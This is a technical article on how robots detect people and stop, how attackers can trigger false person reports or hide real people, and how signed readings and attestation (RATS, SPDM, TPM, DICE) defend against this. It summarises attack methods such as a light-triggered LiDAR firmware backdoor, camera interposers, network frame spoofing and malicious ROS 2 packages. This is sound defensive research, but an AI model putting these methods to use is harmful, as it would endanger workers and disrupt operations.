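# Signed Sensor Readings and Attestation Against False Human Detection in Robots

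## How a robot detects a person and decides to stop

Signed sensor readings and attestation are security measures for machines that act on sensor data. A signed reading includes a cryptographic tag that shows which key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. Attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and of the software and settings it is running. Both matter for robots that share space with people, because these robots slow down or stop when a sensor reports someone nearby. A false person report is a message or detection that wrongly indicates a person is present. Anyone who can produce one can halt the robot, which cannot safely ignore such reports because any of them may be true.

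In its 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) noted that robot applications had traditionally kept operators out of the area while the robot was active. The specification covers robots that work alongside people without fences, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) lists its four methods. The robot can stop whenever a person enters its space, a person can guide it by hand, the robot can limit the force with which it hits anyone, or it can adjust its speed to its distance from people, which is called speed and separation monitoring. Stopping on entry and monitoring the distance both need a sensor that detects people from afar, so these are the two methods that can be exploited by falsely reporting a person.

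### From the scene to the stop signal

A robot detects a person and stops through a series of stages called the sensing chain, which starts with the physical scene. A sensing element picks up light or radio waves from the scene, and firmware inside the sensor turns them into data. A data link carries the data to perception software, which interprets it. A safety controller then slows or stops the robot.

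In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) built a person-detection system for a robot arm that tightens three screws on an engine block while a worker does other jobs nearby. A depth camera records the scene as two pictures, one of colours and one of distances. A neural network on a separate computer takes the colour picture and outputs a rectangle (centre, width and height) with a score for how strongly its contents resemble a person. Nothing in the data identifies a person before this step. The software then looks up the distances inside the rectangle, discards impossible values near zero, keeps the nearest remaining point and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's.

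Meanwhile, another program reads the arm's joint angles and draws a box around its current pose. The system calculates the distance between the worker and that box. If the distance is below the allowed minimum, the system sends a lower speed limit to a safety PLC, an industrial controller built for protective functions, which passes the limit on as a "safe" signal. The robot accepts speed changes mid-task only through this kind of signal.

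Each stage outputs less information than it receives. Two pictures become a rectangle, the rectangle becomes a point, and the safety PLC receives only a speed limit. The PLC cannot distinguish a limit caused by a worker from one caused by a life-size photograph or a forged network message. The word "safe" on its output describes how reliably the PLC handles the number, not whether the number is correct.

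Detecting a person and slowing the robot also takes time. Bricher and Müller flashed a lamp and measured how long the system took to detect it and bring the robot down to the permitted speed. The longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds for a network that locates body joints to 812 milliseconds for one that labels every pixel by body part. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 m in the shorter time and 1.30 m in the longer.

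A safety laser scanner combines most of the chain from detection to stopping in one housing. It sweeps a beam across a plane, times the reflections, and compares the measured distances with a zone that an engineer stored in it during installation. Its output can be just an on/off signal. By convention, "off" means stop, so a broken wire also stops the robot. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855, 2024) describes this class of equipment as having at least a sensing device, a controlling or monitoring device, and either output switches or a safety-related data interface.

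### Sensors and safety ratings

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, distinguishes proximity sensors, which switch when something comes within a set distance, from distance sensors, which output the distance itself. A safety scanner connected only through its on/off output behaves like a proximity sensor. Like a safety scanner, LiDAR times laser light, but general-purpose models output the raw measurements as a point cloud, a list of positions in space that software must interpret. These positions contain errors, so *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (2023) adds an allowance to the stopping calculation for misaligned point clouds and coarse scanner resolution.

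Cameras give the richest description of a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on an industrial arm, that extracts 18 body points from a stereo camera's images and checks the operator's position independently with a combined radar and camera sensor. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, so it keeps working in bad light. A system can also work out a person's position from the radio signal of a worn tag, but only while the person is wearing it. imec, a Belgian research centre, recommends combining several kinds of sensor because fog, bright light and obstructions can each cause camera-based detection to fail.

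Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the laser scanners, safety cameras and pressure-sensitive floors on the market detect obstacles and have great difficulty classifying them, so a driverless cart that rolls past the robot gets the same treatment as a worker. A "person" signal from a scanner therefore usually means only that something is in the zone.

A safety-rated sensor differs from a general perception sensor in how it fails. Its maker has to show that it detects or tolerates its own dangerous faults, and state how reliably it does so using either performance levels (PL, from a to e) or safety integrity levels (SIL). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 robot standard requires PL d and SIL 2 for the safety functions of most robots, and PL b or SIL 1 where the robot is small, slow and weak. These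 levels concern faults such as a dead laser diode or a frozen processor, and do not measure how well the sensor resists someone trying to fool it.

General perception sensors come without any such evidence, and engineers differ in how far they trust them. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, installed depth cameras in two working factory cells but kept them out of the safety signal path. The cameras recorded where people walked, and the system used that record to propose a better protective zone. A safety engineer then reviewed the proposal and decided whether to adopt it. A camera error could make the proposal worse but could not make the cell less safe, and the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Bricher and Müller let a camera control the robot's speed, but they state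 that their system is not safety-certified. One of their networks failed to detect the person at all in certain poses. However, Parma and colleagues note that certified sensors able to track people in real time have begun to reach the market since a 2022 specification for them.

### Slowing, stopping and the safe state

Safety escalation covers every protective step a robot takes on detecting a person. The mildest is to slow down. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the scanner supervises an inner protective field and a surrounding warning field. Outside the warning field the robot runs at full speed, and inside the protective field it stands still. In between, its speed follows a straight line:

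speed factor = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the person's distance from the robot, d₀ is the edge of the protective field and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. When a person is halfway across the warning field, the robot moves at half speed. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* (2021) explains that a graded response is useful because people often only pass by, and a robot that has already slowed can stop sooner if one of them turns towards it.

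A robot can also retreat. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work near a moving person. A controller that could only slow down or stop completed 41 laps. One that could swerve completed 994, but it strayed far from the planned path, and a swerving arm may hit nearby equipment or confuse the operator. A robot can also raise an alarm or hand control to a human, which is common for mobile robots that nobody is standing next to.

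A protective stop automatically halts the robot to keep people from harm and allows work to resume once the hazard has gone. An emergency stop is for unforeseen situations, and a person normally triggers it with the red button. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires both on every robot system, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a manufacturer's safety manual, describes the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The same manual lists the output of a safety-rated presence sensor as a typical trigger for a protective stop, so a false report of a person normally causes this kind of stop.

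Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains the three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power available.

The stop category affects how quickly work can restart. It also affects how the arm supports its load, because an arm without power needs brakes to hold it.

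A machine goes into its safe state when it can no longer rely on its controls. For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe state is usually standstill. When the controller that Parma and colleagues designed can find no safe movement, it brakes as hard as the motors allow until the arm halts. But halting an arm is different from cutting its power. OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when hydraulic pressure fails, and the 2025 robot standard, according to Hartmann and colleagues, requires the arm to hold a safe position when power is lost. Safety doesn't always require standstill, either. ISO 13855 allows for situations in which a machine has reduced the risk as intended while its dangerous parts are still moving.

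### How much distance the robot needs

A robot must start to brake while the person is still some way off, because both of them keep moving until it has stopped. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between person and robot at which the robot can still stop before contact. It is a sum:

protective separation distance = person's travel during reaction and braking + robot's travel during reaction + robot's braking distance + allowance for reach and measurement error

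Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person walking at 1.6 m/s and the robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The sensing chain and the controls take 0.2 s to react. Braking takes another 0.5 s, during which the robot travels 0.25 m. The allowance is 0.2 m.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel during reaction and braking | 1.6 m/s × (0.2 s + 0.5 s) | 1.12 m |
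| Robot's travel during reaction | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.20 m |
| Robot's braking distance | given | 0.25 m |
| Allowance for reach and measurement error | given | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.77 m |

ISO/TS 15066 has the same sum in symbols, which Himmelsbach and colleagues write as Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr. Sh is the distance the person travels, Sr is the distance the robot travels while reacting, and Ss is the robot's braking distance. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor registers it, and Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 0.2 m in the example combines C, Zd and Zr. ISO has since incorporated the specification into its main robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, and Bajrami and colleagues, writing after that revision, size their protective field with a formula of the same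 form. With constant braking at 2 m/s², as the example's 0.5 s and 0.25 m imply, their formula also gives 1.77 m. One of their factory cells had a safety distance of 1.744 m before they proposed a smaller one, so the example's distance is roughly realistic for an installation.

ISO 13855 arranges the terms differently. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula for a moving hazard as S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z. K is the person's speed and T is the total time until the machine has stopped, so K × T is 1.12 m here. DDS and Z cover reach and uncertainty and add up to 0.20 m. SM is the distance the hazard moves. For a robot that does not speed up before braking, SM is the starting speed times T, minus half the deceleration times the square of the braking time, which gives 1.0 × 0.7 − 1.0 × 0.5² = 0.45 m. S is again 1.77 m. If the robot might still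 be accelerating when the person appears, the standard adds another term.

The 1.6 m/s is a walking speed. ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for moving arms and hands, although Pilz notes that the designer may use 1.6 m/s if the calculated distance exceeds half a metre. The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. A person running at 3 m/s would cover 2.1 m in the example's 0.7 s, so a distance of 1.77 m would not protect them.

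A robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. With the same brakes, a robot needs 3.52 m of separation at 2.0 m/s and 1.08 m at 0.5 m/s. This is why slowing down early helps so much, and why ISO/TS 15066 lets the separation distance vary continuously with the speeds of the robot and the person. A large fixed zone lets the robot work fast, but more passers-by enter it, and Bajrami and colleagues observe that each one causes a stop and a restart.

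A security check would add to the robot's reaction time. During each extra 0.1 s, the person comes 0.16 m closer and the robot 0.10 m, so a check that takes 0.1 s would increase the required separation distance from 1.77 m to 2.03 m.

### The cryptographic terms

Checking that a reading is genuine takes a small vocabulary. Suppose a scanner sends the message "object at 1.5 m".

A hash is a short value that a public formula computes from any piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a completely different hash, so matching hashes prove, for all practical purposes, that two pieces of data are identical. An attacker who alters a message can also compute a new hash to go with it, so a matching hash doesn't prove who sent the message.

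A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key shared by the scanner and the receiver. The scanner computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match proves that someone with the key made the tag for exactly this message. This identifies the scanner if only the scanner and the receiver have the key, but if twenty sensors share it, any of them could have forged the message.

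A digital signature uses two keys instead. The scanner signs its data with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the object at 1.5 m is a person rather than a mannequin.

A public key is a number that doesn't by itself identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer such as the scanner's manufacturer, that ties a public key to a named device. It proves that the issuer vouched for the connection, so it is only as trustworthy as the issuer.

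An attacker can get past all of this by replaying a recorded message, because yesterday's signed message still carries a valid signature today. The message lacks freshness, the assurance that a reading is recent. One remedy is a nonce, a value used only once. The verifier checks signatures and attestation and tells the safety controller the result. It sends the scanner an unpredictable nonce, and the scanner includes it in its signed reply. The right nonce in the reply proves that the scanner signed it after the verifier sent the nonce.

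The scanner's root of trust is a hardware component that guards the private key and makes the first check on the software as it starts. The designer assumes that this component behaves correctly. The other proofs depend on the root of trust, which proves nothing by itself, and they no longer hold if an attacker breaks it.

During attestation, the scanner hashes its firmware and settings, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved versions. A valid attestation proves which software and settings the device had loaded when it took the measurement, but not that the approved software is free of flaws.

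## Assessing what a false person report can do and where it can enter

### Why robots stop on weak evidence

A robot can make two mistakes about people. If it misses someone who is there, it may kill them. If it stops for someone who isn't, the usual cost is a little lost time. Designers therefore make robots stop on weak evidence, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how weak. Let p be the probability that a report of a person is true, M the cost of failing to stop for a real person, and N the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice whenever

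p × M > (1 − p) × N, or equivalently p > N / (N + M)

If a needless stop costs €50 in lost work and a missed person costs €5 million, the robot should stop for any report with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true.

An attacker can exploit this rule repeatedly. If they send 999 false reports for every true one, each report still has one chance in 1,000 of being true. That is a hundred times the threshold, so the robot should stop all 1,000 times and lose about €50,000 of work. It should do so even if an attack is known to be under way, unless something distinguishes the false reports from the true one.

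The same problem affects the score that a detector attaches to each person it finds. Engineers choose a minimum score, and the robot reacts to every detection above it. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, inserted false people into LiDAR data. In two recordings, the fakes had average scores of 0.35 and 0.37, while the median score for real people was 0.21. A minimum high enough to reject the average fake would also have rejected at least half of the detections of real people.

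A lost signal also stops a robot, even though it is no evidence of a person, so an attacker who can jam the link doesn't have to forge anything. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested a humanoid that receives its stop commands by radio. They interrupted the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and the robot halted in all 12 trials.

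Safety ratings cover chance faults, so they are a poor guide to attacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that a chance reflection and an attacker's laser can cause the same perception error. The reflection causes it only occasionally, but an attacker can repeat it all day or save it for the worst moment. An assessor therefore has to ask who could cause a false report, what access they would need and what they would gain.

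### What an attacker can gain

An attacker's simplest aim is to halt the robot. A saboteur can hold up a production line this way, and an extortionist can demand money to stop doing it. If the robot retreats from people or steers around them, an attacker can also influence where it goes by choosing where the false person appears.

Other attackers may mainly target the staff. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the robot stays still after every stop until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed this on a control panel. Each false report therefore takes up someone's time and can bring them to a place the attacker chooses. If the quickest way to restart the robot is an override with less protection, repeated false reports give the operator a reason to use it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar aim for attacks on robots that check each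 other's work, where abnormal sensor data can make the checker reject completed tasks, repeat its diagnostics or halt the workflow.

An attacker may also want staff to distrust the safeguard. After fifty false alarms, staff expect the next one to be false, and someone may bypass the sensor. If they do, the robot remains dangerous to real people after the attack ends.

These aims call for different kinds of deception. To halt a robot, a false report only has to pass a lenient detector for a moment. To redirect it, the false person has to stay in a plausible place while the robot moves. To make staff distrust the safeguard, the reports should be obviously false to anyone nearby.

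### Whether a needless stop does harm

A needless stop is mostly harmless for an arm bolted to the floor. Ding and colleagues call machines "fail-passive" if they come to a harmless standstill without power, and they include fixed arms and driverless factory vehicles in this group. Hallyburton and Pajic likewise classify an emergency stop and an abandoned mission as "fail-safe" outcomes, because the vehicle remains intact.

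A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, so its safe state is standing balanced, which requires working motors and software. Braking too hard can also make it fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stopping movement alone and estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill.

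None of their 12 trials with a lost connection ended in a fall. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in five, and the robot was moving a one-inch cube around a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. The fall rate greatly affects the earlier calculation. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall as costly as a missed person, the average cost of a needless stop would rise from €50 to about €5,050. The robot should then stop only for reports with at least one chance in 1,000 of being true, and the attacker with 999 false reports for every true one would have made stopping and continuing about equally bad.

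Evidence for other direct harms is thinner. Ding and colleagues note that interrupting a robot while it handles a workpiece may leave the piece in an unknown state. A half-gripped part could fall, but they don't report that this happened. Hallyburton and Pajic cite earlier work in which false LiDAR data caused a vehicle to brake hard. Such braking also endangers the traffic behind, but this is an inference from ordinary driving, and their tests did not record it.

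The harm from an abandoned task depends on the task. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that fails to deliver a patient's medication after someone else has sent it on an errand. A designer can't treat every needless stop as equally harmful, because a late drug may do far more harm than a late engine part that only costs money.

The best-documented danger is that people disable safeguards that get in their way. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them occupational safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were disabled or bypassed on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In wood and metalworking, the total was 39.6%. Of the respondents, 25.7% knew of a resulting accident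 and another 27.1% knew of a near accident. About half (50.7%) said a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard.

Another of the insurers' publications, DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), cites an expert estimate that bypassed safeguards cause more than a quarter of all work accidents on machines. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article written with the insurers, explains that workers experience a protective device as harassment when it doesn't suit the way they operate, clean or repair the machine, which gives them a strong incentive to tamper with it.

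However, the survey also found that workers least often bypass protective devices such as light barriers, the category closest to a robot's person sensor. Of the respondents, 14.9% said that this happened frequently or permanently, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that people generally find such devices less of a hindrance, an advantage that a stream of false stops would take away. The survey did not ask about robots or false alarms, so it supports the worry about false person reports only by analogy. Its figures are also estimates by people whom the insurers recruited at trade fairs, through journals and on social media.

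Respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards" as a remedy (72.4%), such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery. Such a camera should cause fewer needless stops in normal operation and so give workers less reason to bypass it. But it also puts more software between the scene and the stop signal, which gives an attacker more places to enter.

### Finding the entry points

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) demonstrate a systematic way to find these places. They diagrammed every data flow in a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud, marked six interfaces where data crosses into or out of the parts the operator protects, and listed what an attacker could do at each. At the interface for an external camera, for instance, an attacker could substitute a fake video source or insert phantom objects into the genuine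 frames. They ran no experiments themselves, but other researchers have demonstrated attacks at several of these interfaces.

Lasers, false radar echoes and projected images can deceive an unmodified sensor without any access to the robot. Interference can also act directly on the sensing element. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) describes experiments in which electromagnetic interference altered camera images down to single pixels. The effect occurred in CCD chips but not in CMOS chips, which have largely replaced them, so it matters mainly for professional equipment that still uses CCDs.

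### The LiDAR firmware experiment

An attacker who controls a sensor's firmware can do more than one who only manipulates the scene, because the firmware controls everything the sensor outputs. Hallyburton and Pajic put malicious code into the firmware of an Ouster LiDAR, with help from the company's engineers in a closed test environment. The experiment therefore shows what compromised firmware can do, but not that an outsider could get it into Ouster's products. They argue that a real attacker could enter through a component supplier, a firmware update or a maintenance interface, and that one modified version could reach every sensor in a production run. Firmware signing would not necessarily prevent this, because someone could insert the code before the manufacturer signs it.

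The code stays inactive until it receives a brief light signal from outside. The researchers activated it from about 45 m away indoors and 90 m outdoors, and on a vehicle driving past at about 56 km/h, without network access or precise aim. Once active, the code can force the sensor into a fault, add points in the shape of a person, or remove a real object's points. It acts after the sensor has processed its measurements and before the point cloud leaves the device, so the altered data has the normal format and timing.

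Outdoors, ambient light occasionally activated the code, and an attempt to activate it through the window of a commercial building failed.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested whether perception software would classify the added points as a person. They adapted an existing 3D object detector, using 7,438 labelled indoor samples for training and testing, then ran it on two recordings of the attack. It detected the false person in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%) in the longer recording, and in every frame in which the figure was walking in the other.

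The false figure also had a natural point density. Its points were 1.3 cm apart at 2.0 m, and those of real pedestrians were 2.3 cm apart at 3.7 m. LiDAR point spacing grows in proportion to distance, so the false figure's points would have been about 2.4 cm apart at 3.7 m. A filter that looks for unnaturally dense or sparse objects would have had little basis for rejecting it.

The 77% success rate applies only to this detector, which the researchers trained themselves and which could report only people. A detector that also had categories for posts, trolleys and machines might have labelled the fake differently. Hallyburton and Pajic present the test as a check that the fake survives one stage of perception, not as a benchmark.

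They then tried each effect once on a tactical autonomous vehicle with unmodified production software. They activated the code from about 30 m away, under supervision, while the vehicle was following a route of GPS points:

- A forced sensor fault led to an emergency stop, although the camera showed a clear path.
- False people across the path made the vehicle manoeuvre to avoid them. They kept reappearing, and it eventually abandoned its mission.
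- When the code removed the points belonging to a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel.

The vehicle's cameras were working normally and its software combined their images with the LiDAR data, but this prevented none of the three outcomes. The researchers' explanation is that the software relied heavily on LiDAR for the shape of nearby obstacles. This is an inference, because they didn't examine the software's internal workings. A robot that gives more weight to its cameras might react differently.

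A single demonstration of each effect proves that it is possible but doesn't show how often it would occur. Outsiders will also find the vehicle tests hard to check. The researchers are withholding the firmware, partly to prevent misuse, and the vehicle footage, because of confidentiality obligations to a partner.

The risk of collision matters even to a designer worried only about needless stops, because anyone who can add a false person at this stage can also remove a real one. An assessment should therefore rate firmware access by the worse of the two outcomes.

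### Camera links and networks

The next entry point is the connection between the sensor and the computer. In many devices, a camera chip sends images to the processor over a standard interface called CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that an attacker can replace the camera with an inexpensive, commercially available video adapter and play a prepared video. The processor accepts the video as its own camera's output because the interface doesn't authenticate the source. If the device signs images only after this point, it will put a valid signature on the fake ones.

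Nagaraja and colleagues include a related attack in their threat model. An interposer, a small circuit inserted between the camera and the processor, can alter genuine frames as they pass. It needs no software privileges, and software checks can't detect the change because they receive only the altered frames. Nagaraja and colleagues credit the practical demonstration to Liu and colleagues, who in 2022 injected thin strips of light into a camera's image data. Installing such a circuit requires sustained physical access, which is easier to imagine for a delivery robot in a repair shop than for an arm in a locked production hall.

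Other cameras send their images over an ordinary data network, where an attacker needs only a device in the right position on that network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that briefly interrupts a vehicle camera's stream, sends prepared frames showing a stop sign or a red light, and then restores the stream. The detector recognised the stop sign, and the driver assistance system gave the command to stop. A less conspicuous version leaves the stream running and replaces only a horizontal strip of the picture. The frames showed only signs and lights, but the same tool could send a picture of a person.

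### False messages from inside the robot's software

Authentication on the network makes that attack harder but doesn't help against malicious code on the robot's own computer. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework that programs use to exchange messages such as camera images and joint angles. Its security extension, SROS 2, authenticates and encrypts these messages. Shen and colleagues altered the messages before SROS 2 processed them, so the false data went out as authenticated traffic.

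They only needed the victim to run a software package that contained their code, and didn't need administrator rights or the cryptographic keys. ROS 2 users are exposed to this risk because they often install ready-made packages from third parties. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ROS-related packages on the distribution platform Docker. About 4,400 came from outside the major verified publishers, and people had downloaded them 7.6 million times. A malicious package would be one of many from such sources, though these figures don't show that any of them is malicious.

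The researchers tested the attack on a robot arm that was picking up and placing objects. In all 200 runs, 100 with SROS 2 and 100 without it, they made the arm do something else while the operator's display showed the planned task. The attack delayed each message by less than 3 milliseconds, and messages were 33 milliseconds apart. The researchers also built four statistical checks to detect forged data. The best one caught 13% of the attacks, and one caught none.

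Shen and colleagues forged joint readings and a picture of the finished task, not person detections. They considered it impractical to forge several live camera streams at once. But a false person report may well be easier to produce than their forgeries, because their data had to match the whole course of a task, while a report that halts a robot may consist of one message with a position and a score. They propose that a trusted component sign each reading when the sensor takes it, before other software can alter it.

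### Blocking a humanoid through its safety filter

An attacker may not have to falsify any data. Bao and colleagues studied safety filters, programs that check a robot's movement commands and change them when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. A typical filter calculates a number φ that is positive when the robot is in danger. It then looks for a command that makes φ fall at a required rate while staying as close as possible to the original command.

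Engineers have to choose this rate, and both directions carry a risk. If it is too low, a fast-moving arm may hit the obstacle before it can turn away. If it is too high, the motors may be unable to achieve it. For a single obstacle constraint, a suitable command exists only if

C − D − L ≥ 0

Here C is the fastest decrease in φ that the motors can produce in the robot's current state, D is the required rate, and L is the rate at which φ would rise without any motor command. C depends on the robot's posture, so settings that work in one posture can leave the filter without a solution in another.

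The attacker gets the robot into such a posture by making an ordinary request. The robot can complete either the request or its original task on its own, but if it does the request first, it then collides or gets stuck during the original task. Bao and colleagues found such requests for all seven filters they examined in simulation, and they reproduced one failure for each filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their search program succeeded in 65.5% of its trials, compared with 35.2% for random guesses.

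This attacker must know the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the task the robot is about to do. The tests on the real robot used only its upper body and a single fixed obstacle. Manufacturers don't yet include these filters in their humanoids' default configurations, so the work is a warning about a design rather than about robots already in use.

The sensor readings were accurate throughout. In the first set of simulations, though, Bao and colleagues chose both the obstacle's position and the request, and an attacker who can insert a phantom person would have much the same freedom. The robot can't collide with a phantom, but the phantom might block the task by leaving the filter with no permissible command. The researchers did not test this combination.

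### Comparing the entry points

The table follows the sensing chain from the scene to the robot's controls. Of its cases, only the LiDAR firmware experiment tested a false person.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Documented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical scene | A view of the sensor, or a chance to place something in front of it | Earlier laser attacks that added false points to LiDAR data, which Hallyburton and Pajic review |
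| Sensing element | A transmitter that can interfere with the camera | Altered pixels in CCD cameras, in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* |
| Sensor firmware | One opportunity during supply, updating or maintenance | False people, hidden obstacles and forced faults, by Hallyburton and Pajic |
| Internal camera link | Sustained physical access to the robot | Altered frames in the 2022 demonstration cited by Nagaraja and colleagues |
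| Camera network | A device between the camera and the computer | A false stop sign, in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* |
| Robot software | A malicious package that the victim runs | Forged joint readings and images, by Shen and colleagues |
| Task requests and safety filter | An ordinary user's access, with detailed knowledge of the robot and its surroundings | Collisions and blocked tasks, by Bao and colleagues |

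A designer can remove the rows that don't apply to a particular installation. Most of them apply to the camera-based cell that Bricher and Müller built around an engine block, because its images pass through a separate computer on the way to the safety PLC. A laser scanner with only an on/off output has no images to replace, but an attacker can still target its firmware, its stored protective zone, its cable or the scene.

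The designer can then weigh the access each remaining row requires against the harm a stop would do where the robot works. For an arm in a locked hall, where a needless stop costs €50, an interposer on a camera link may deserve little attention. A humanoid in a hospital corridor is a harder case because any visitor can put something in front of its sensors, and a badly timed stop could make it fall or delay medication that somebody urgently needs.

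## Verifying the sensor's identity and software

Several attacks on the sensing chain replace the sensor or its software, for example by connecting a video adapter instead of a camera or by installing modified firmware. Attestation can expose both, because a substitute device lacks the sensor's secret key and modified firmware has a different hash. Preparation for attestation starts in the factory, and every update, repair or replacement requires repeating parts of it.

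### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the usual vocabulary for attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The attester is the device being checked, here the sensor. It produces evidence, a set of statements about itself that it normally signs. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of the approved firmware and settings, and issues a result. The relying party, here the robot's safety controller, acts on that result.

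The verifier checks whether a scanner is running approved firmware, and the safety controller, as the relying party, determines whether that is enough for the arm to move at full speed. This division keeps the safety controller simple, because it needs to recognise only the verifier's signature, not every sensor manufacturer's data format. The controller treats the sensor as untrusted by default, so a missing result counts as a failure.

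The verifier can run on a factory server or on the robot itself. A mobile robot cannot reach a verifier on a server when it loses its network connection, for example in a lift, so an on-board verifier is usually better. However, an attacker who takes over the robot's computer may also control an on-board verifier.

A robot with six sensors is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. One component can collect evidence from all the others and pass it on, as the main module of a large network router does for the modules in its other slots.

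### Creating and certifying the key

The manufacturer can generate a private key elsewhere and copy it into the sensor, or the sensor can generate its own. If the manufacturer copies keys, the factory handles every one of them, so it has to protect both the system that generates them and the route to the sensor. Birkholz and colleagues point out that encrypting the keys in transit doesn't remove the problem, because someone must first deliver the encryption key securely.

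If the sensor generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip. The factory must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that sensor. An attacker who can substitute their own public key at this step gets a genuine certificate for a fake sensor.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) strongly recommends giving every device a different key. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computer hardware, and SPDM is a protocol that lets one device authenticate another and request information about the software it is running. ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard in *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

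In SPDM, a chain of certificates usually connects the sensor to its manufacturer. The manufacturer's root key signs an intermediate certificate, whose key signs the sensor's own certificate. The verifier needs only the root's public key to check the whole chain. SPDM also allows the manufacturer to load the sensor's public key directly into the robot in a trusted environment. This avoids certificates, but the key of every replacement sensor then has to be loaded the same way.

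### Protecting the key inside the sensor

One option is a separate security chip, commonly a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip keeps the private key and signs with it, so malicious code on the sensor's main processor can request signatures but can't simply copy the key. However, a TPM relies on other code to supply hashes of the sensor's software, so the evidence is only as reliable as that code. A TPM also adds a component to each sensor and can be slow. Haider and Rinner, in *Securing Cloud-Based IoT Applications with Trustworthy Sensing*, cite an earlier TPM-based design that took 1.92 seconds for an attestation. That delay is acceptable when a robot starts up but far too long while a person is approaching.

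Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes an alternative for devices without a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) derives a secret from the device and its software each time the device starts. The manufacturer gives each chip a random unique device secret (UDS). After a reset, DICE hashes the first code that is about to run and combines the two values, for example with this formula:

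CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

H is a hash function, and HMAC is a message authentication code built from one. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), from which the sensor can derive its signing key. DICE then blocks access to the UDS, erases any traces of it from memory and passes the CDI to the first code. If an attacker has replaced that code, the CDI is different, and the attacker's code can't calculate the old one because it can't read the UDS.

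The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains that each start-up stage combines its own secret with the hash of the next stage to produce the next secret. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage that includes this hash. If a later stage has been altered, the intact stage before it still signs its certificate, so every signature in the chain is valid and only the hash in the certificate reveals the change. A verifier that checks the signatures but doesn't compare the hashes with the expected values would accept the altered software.

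DICE doesn't measure itself, so if the manufacturer can update it, customers have to trust the update process. Anyone who obtains the CDI of a sensor with approved firmware may be able to impersonate that sensor. The Trusted Computing Group also makes it optional to include configuration data in the measurement, so altered settings may go undetected.

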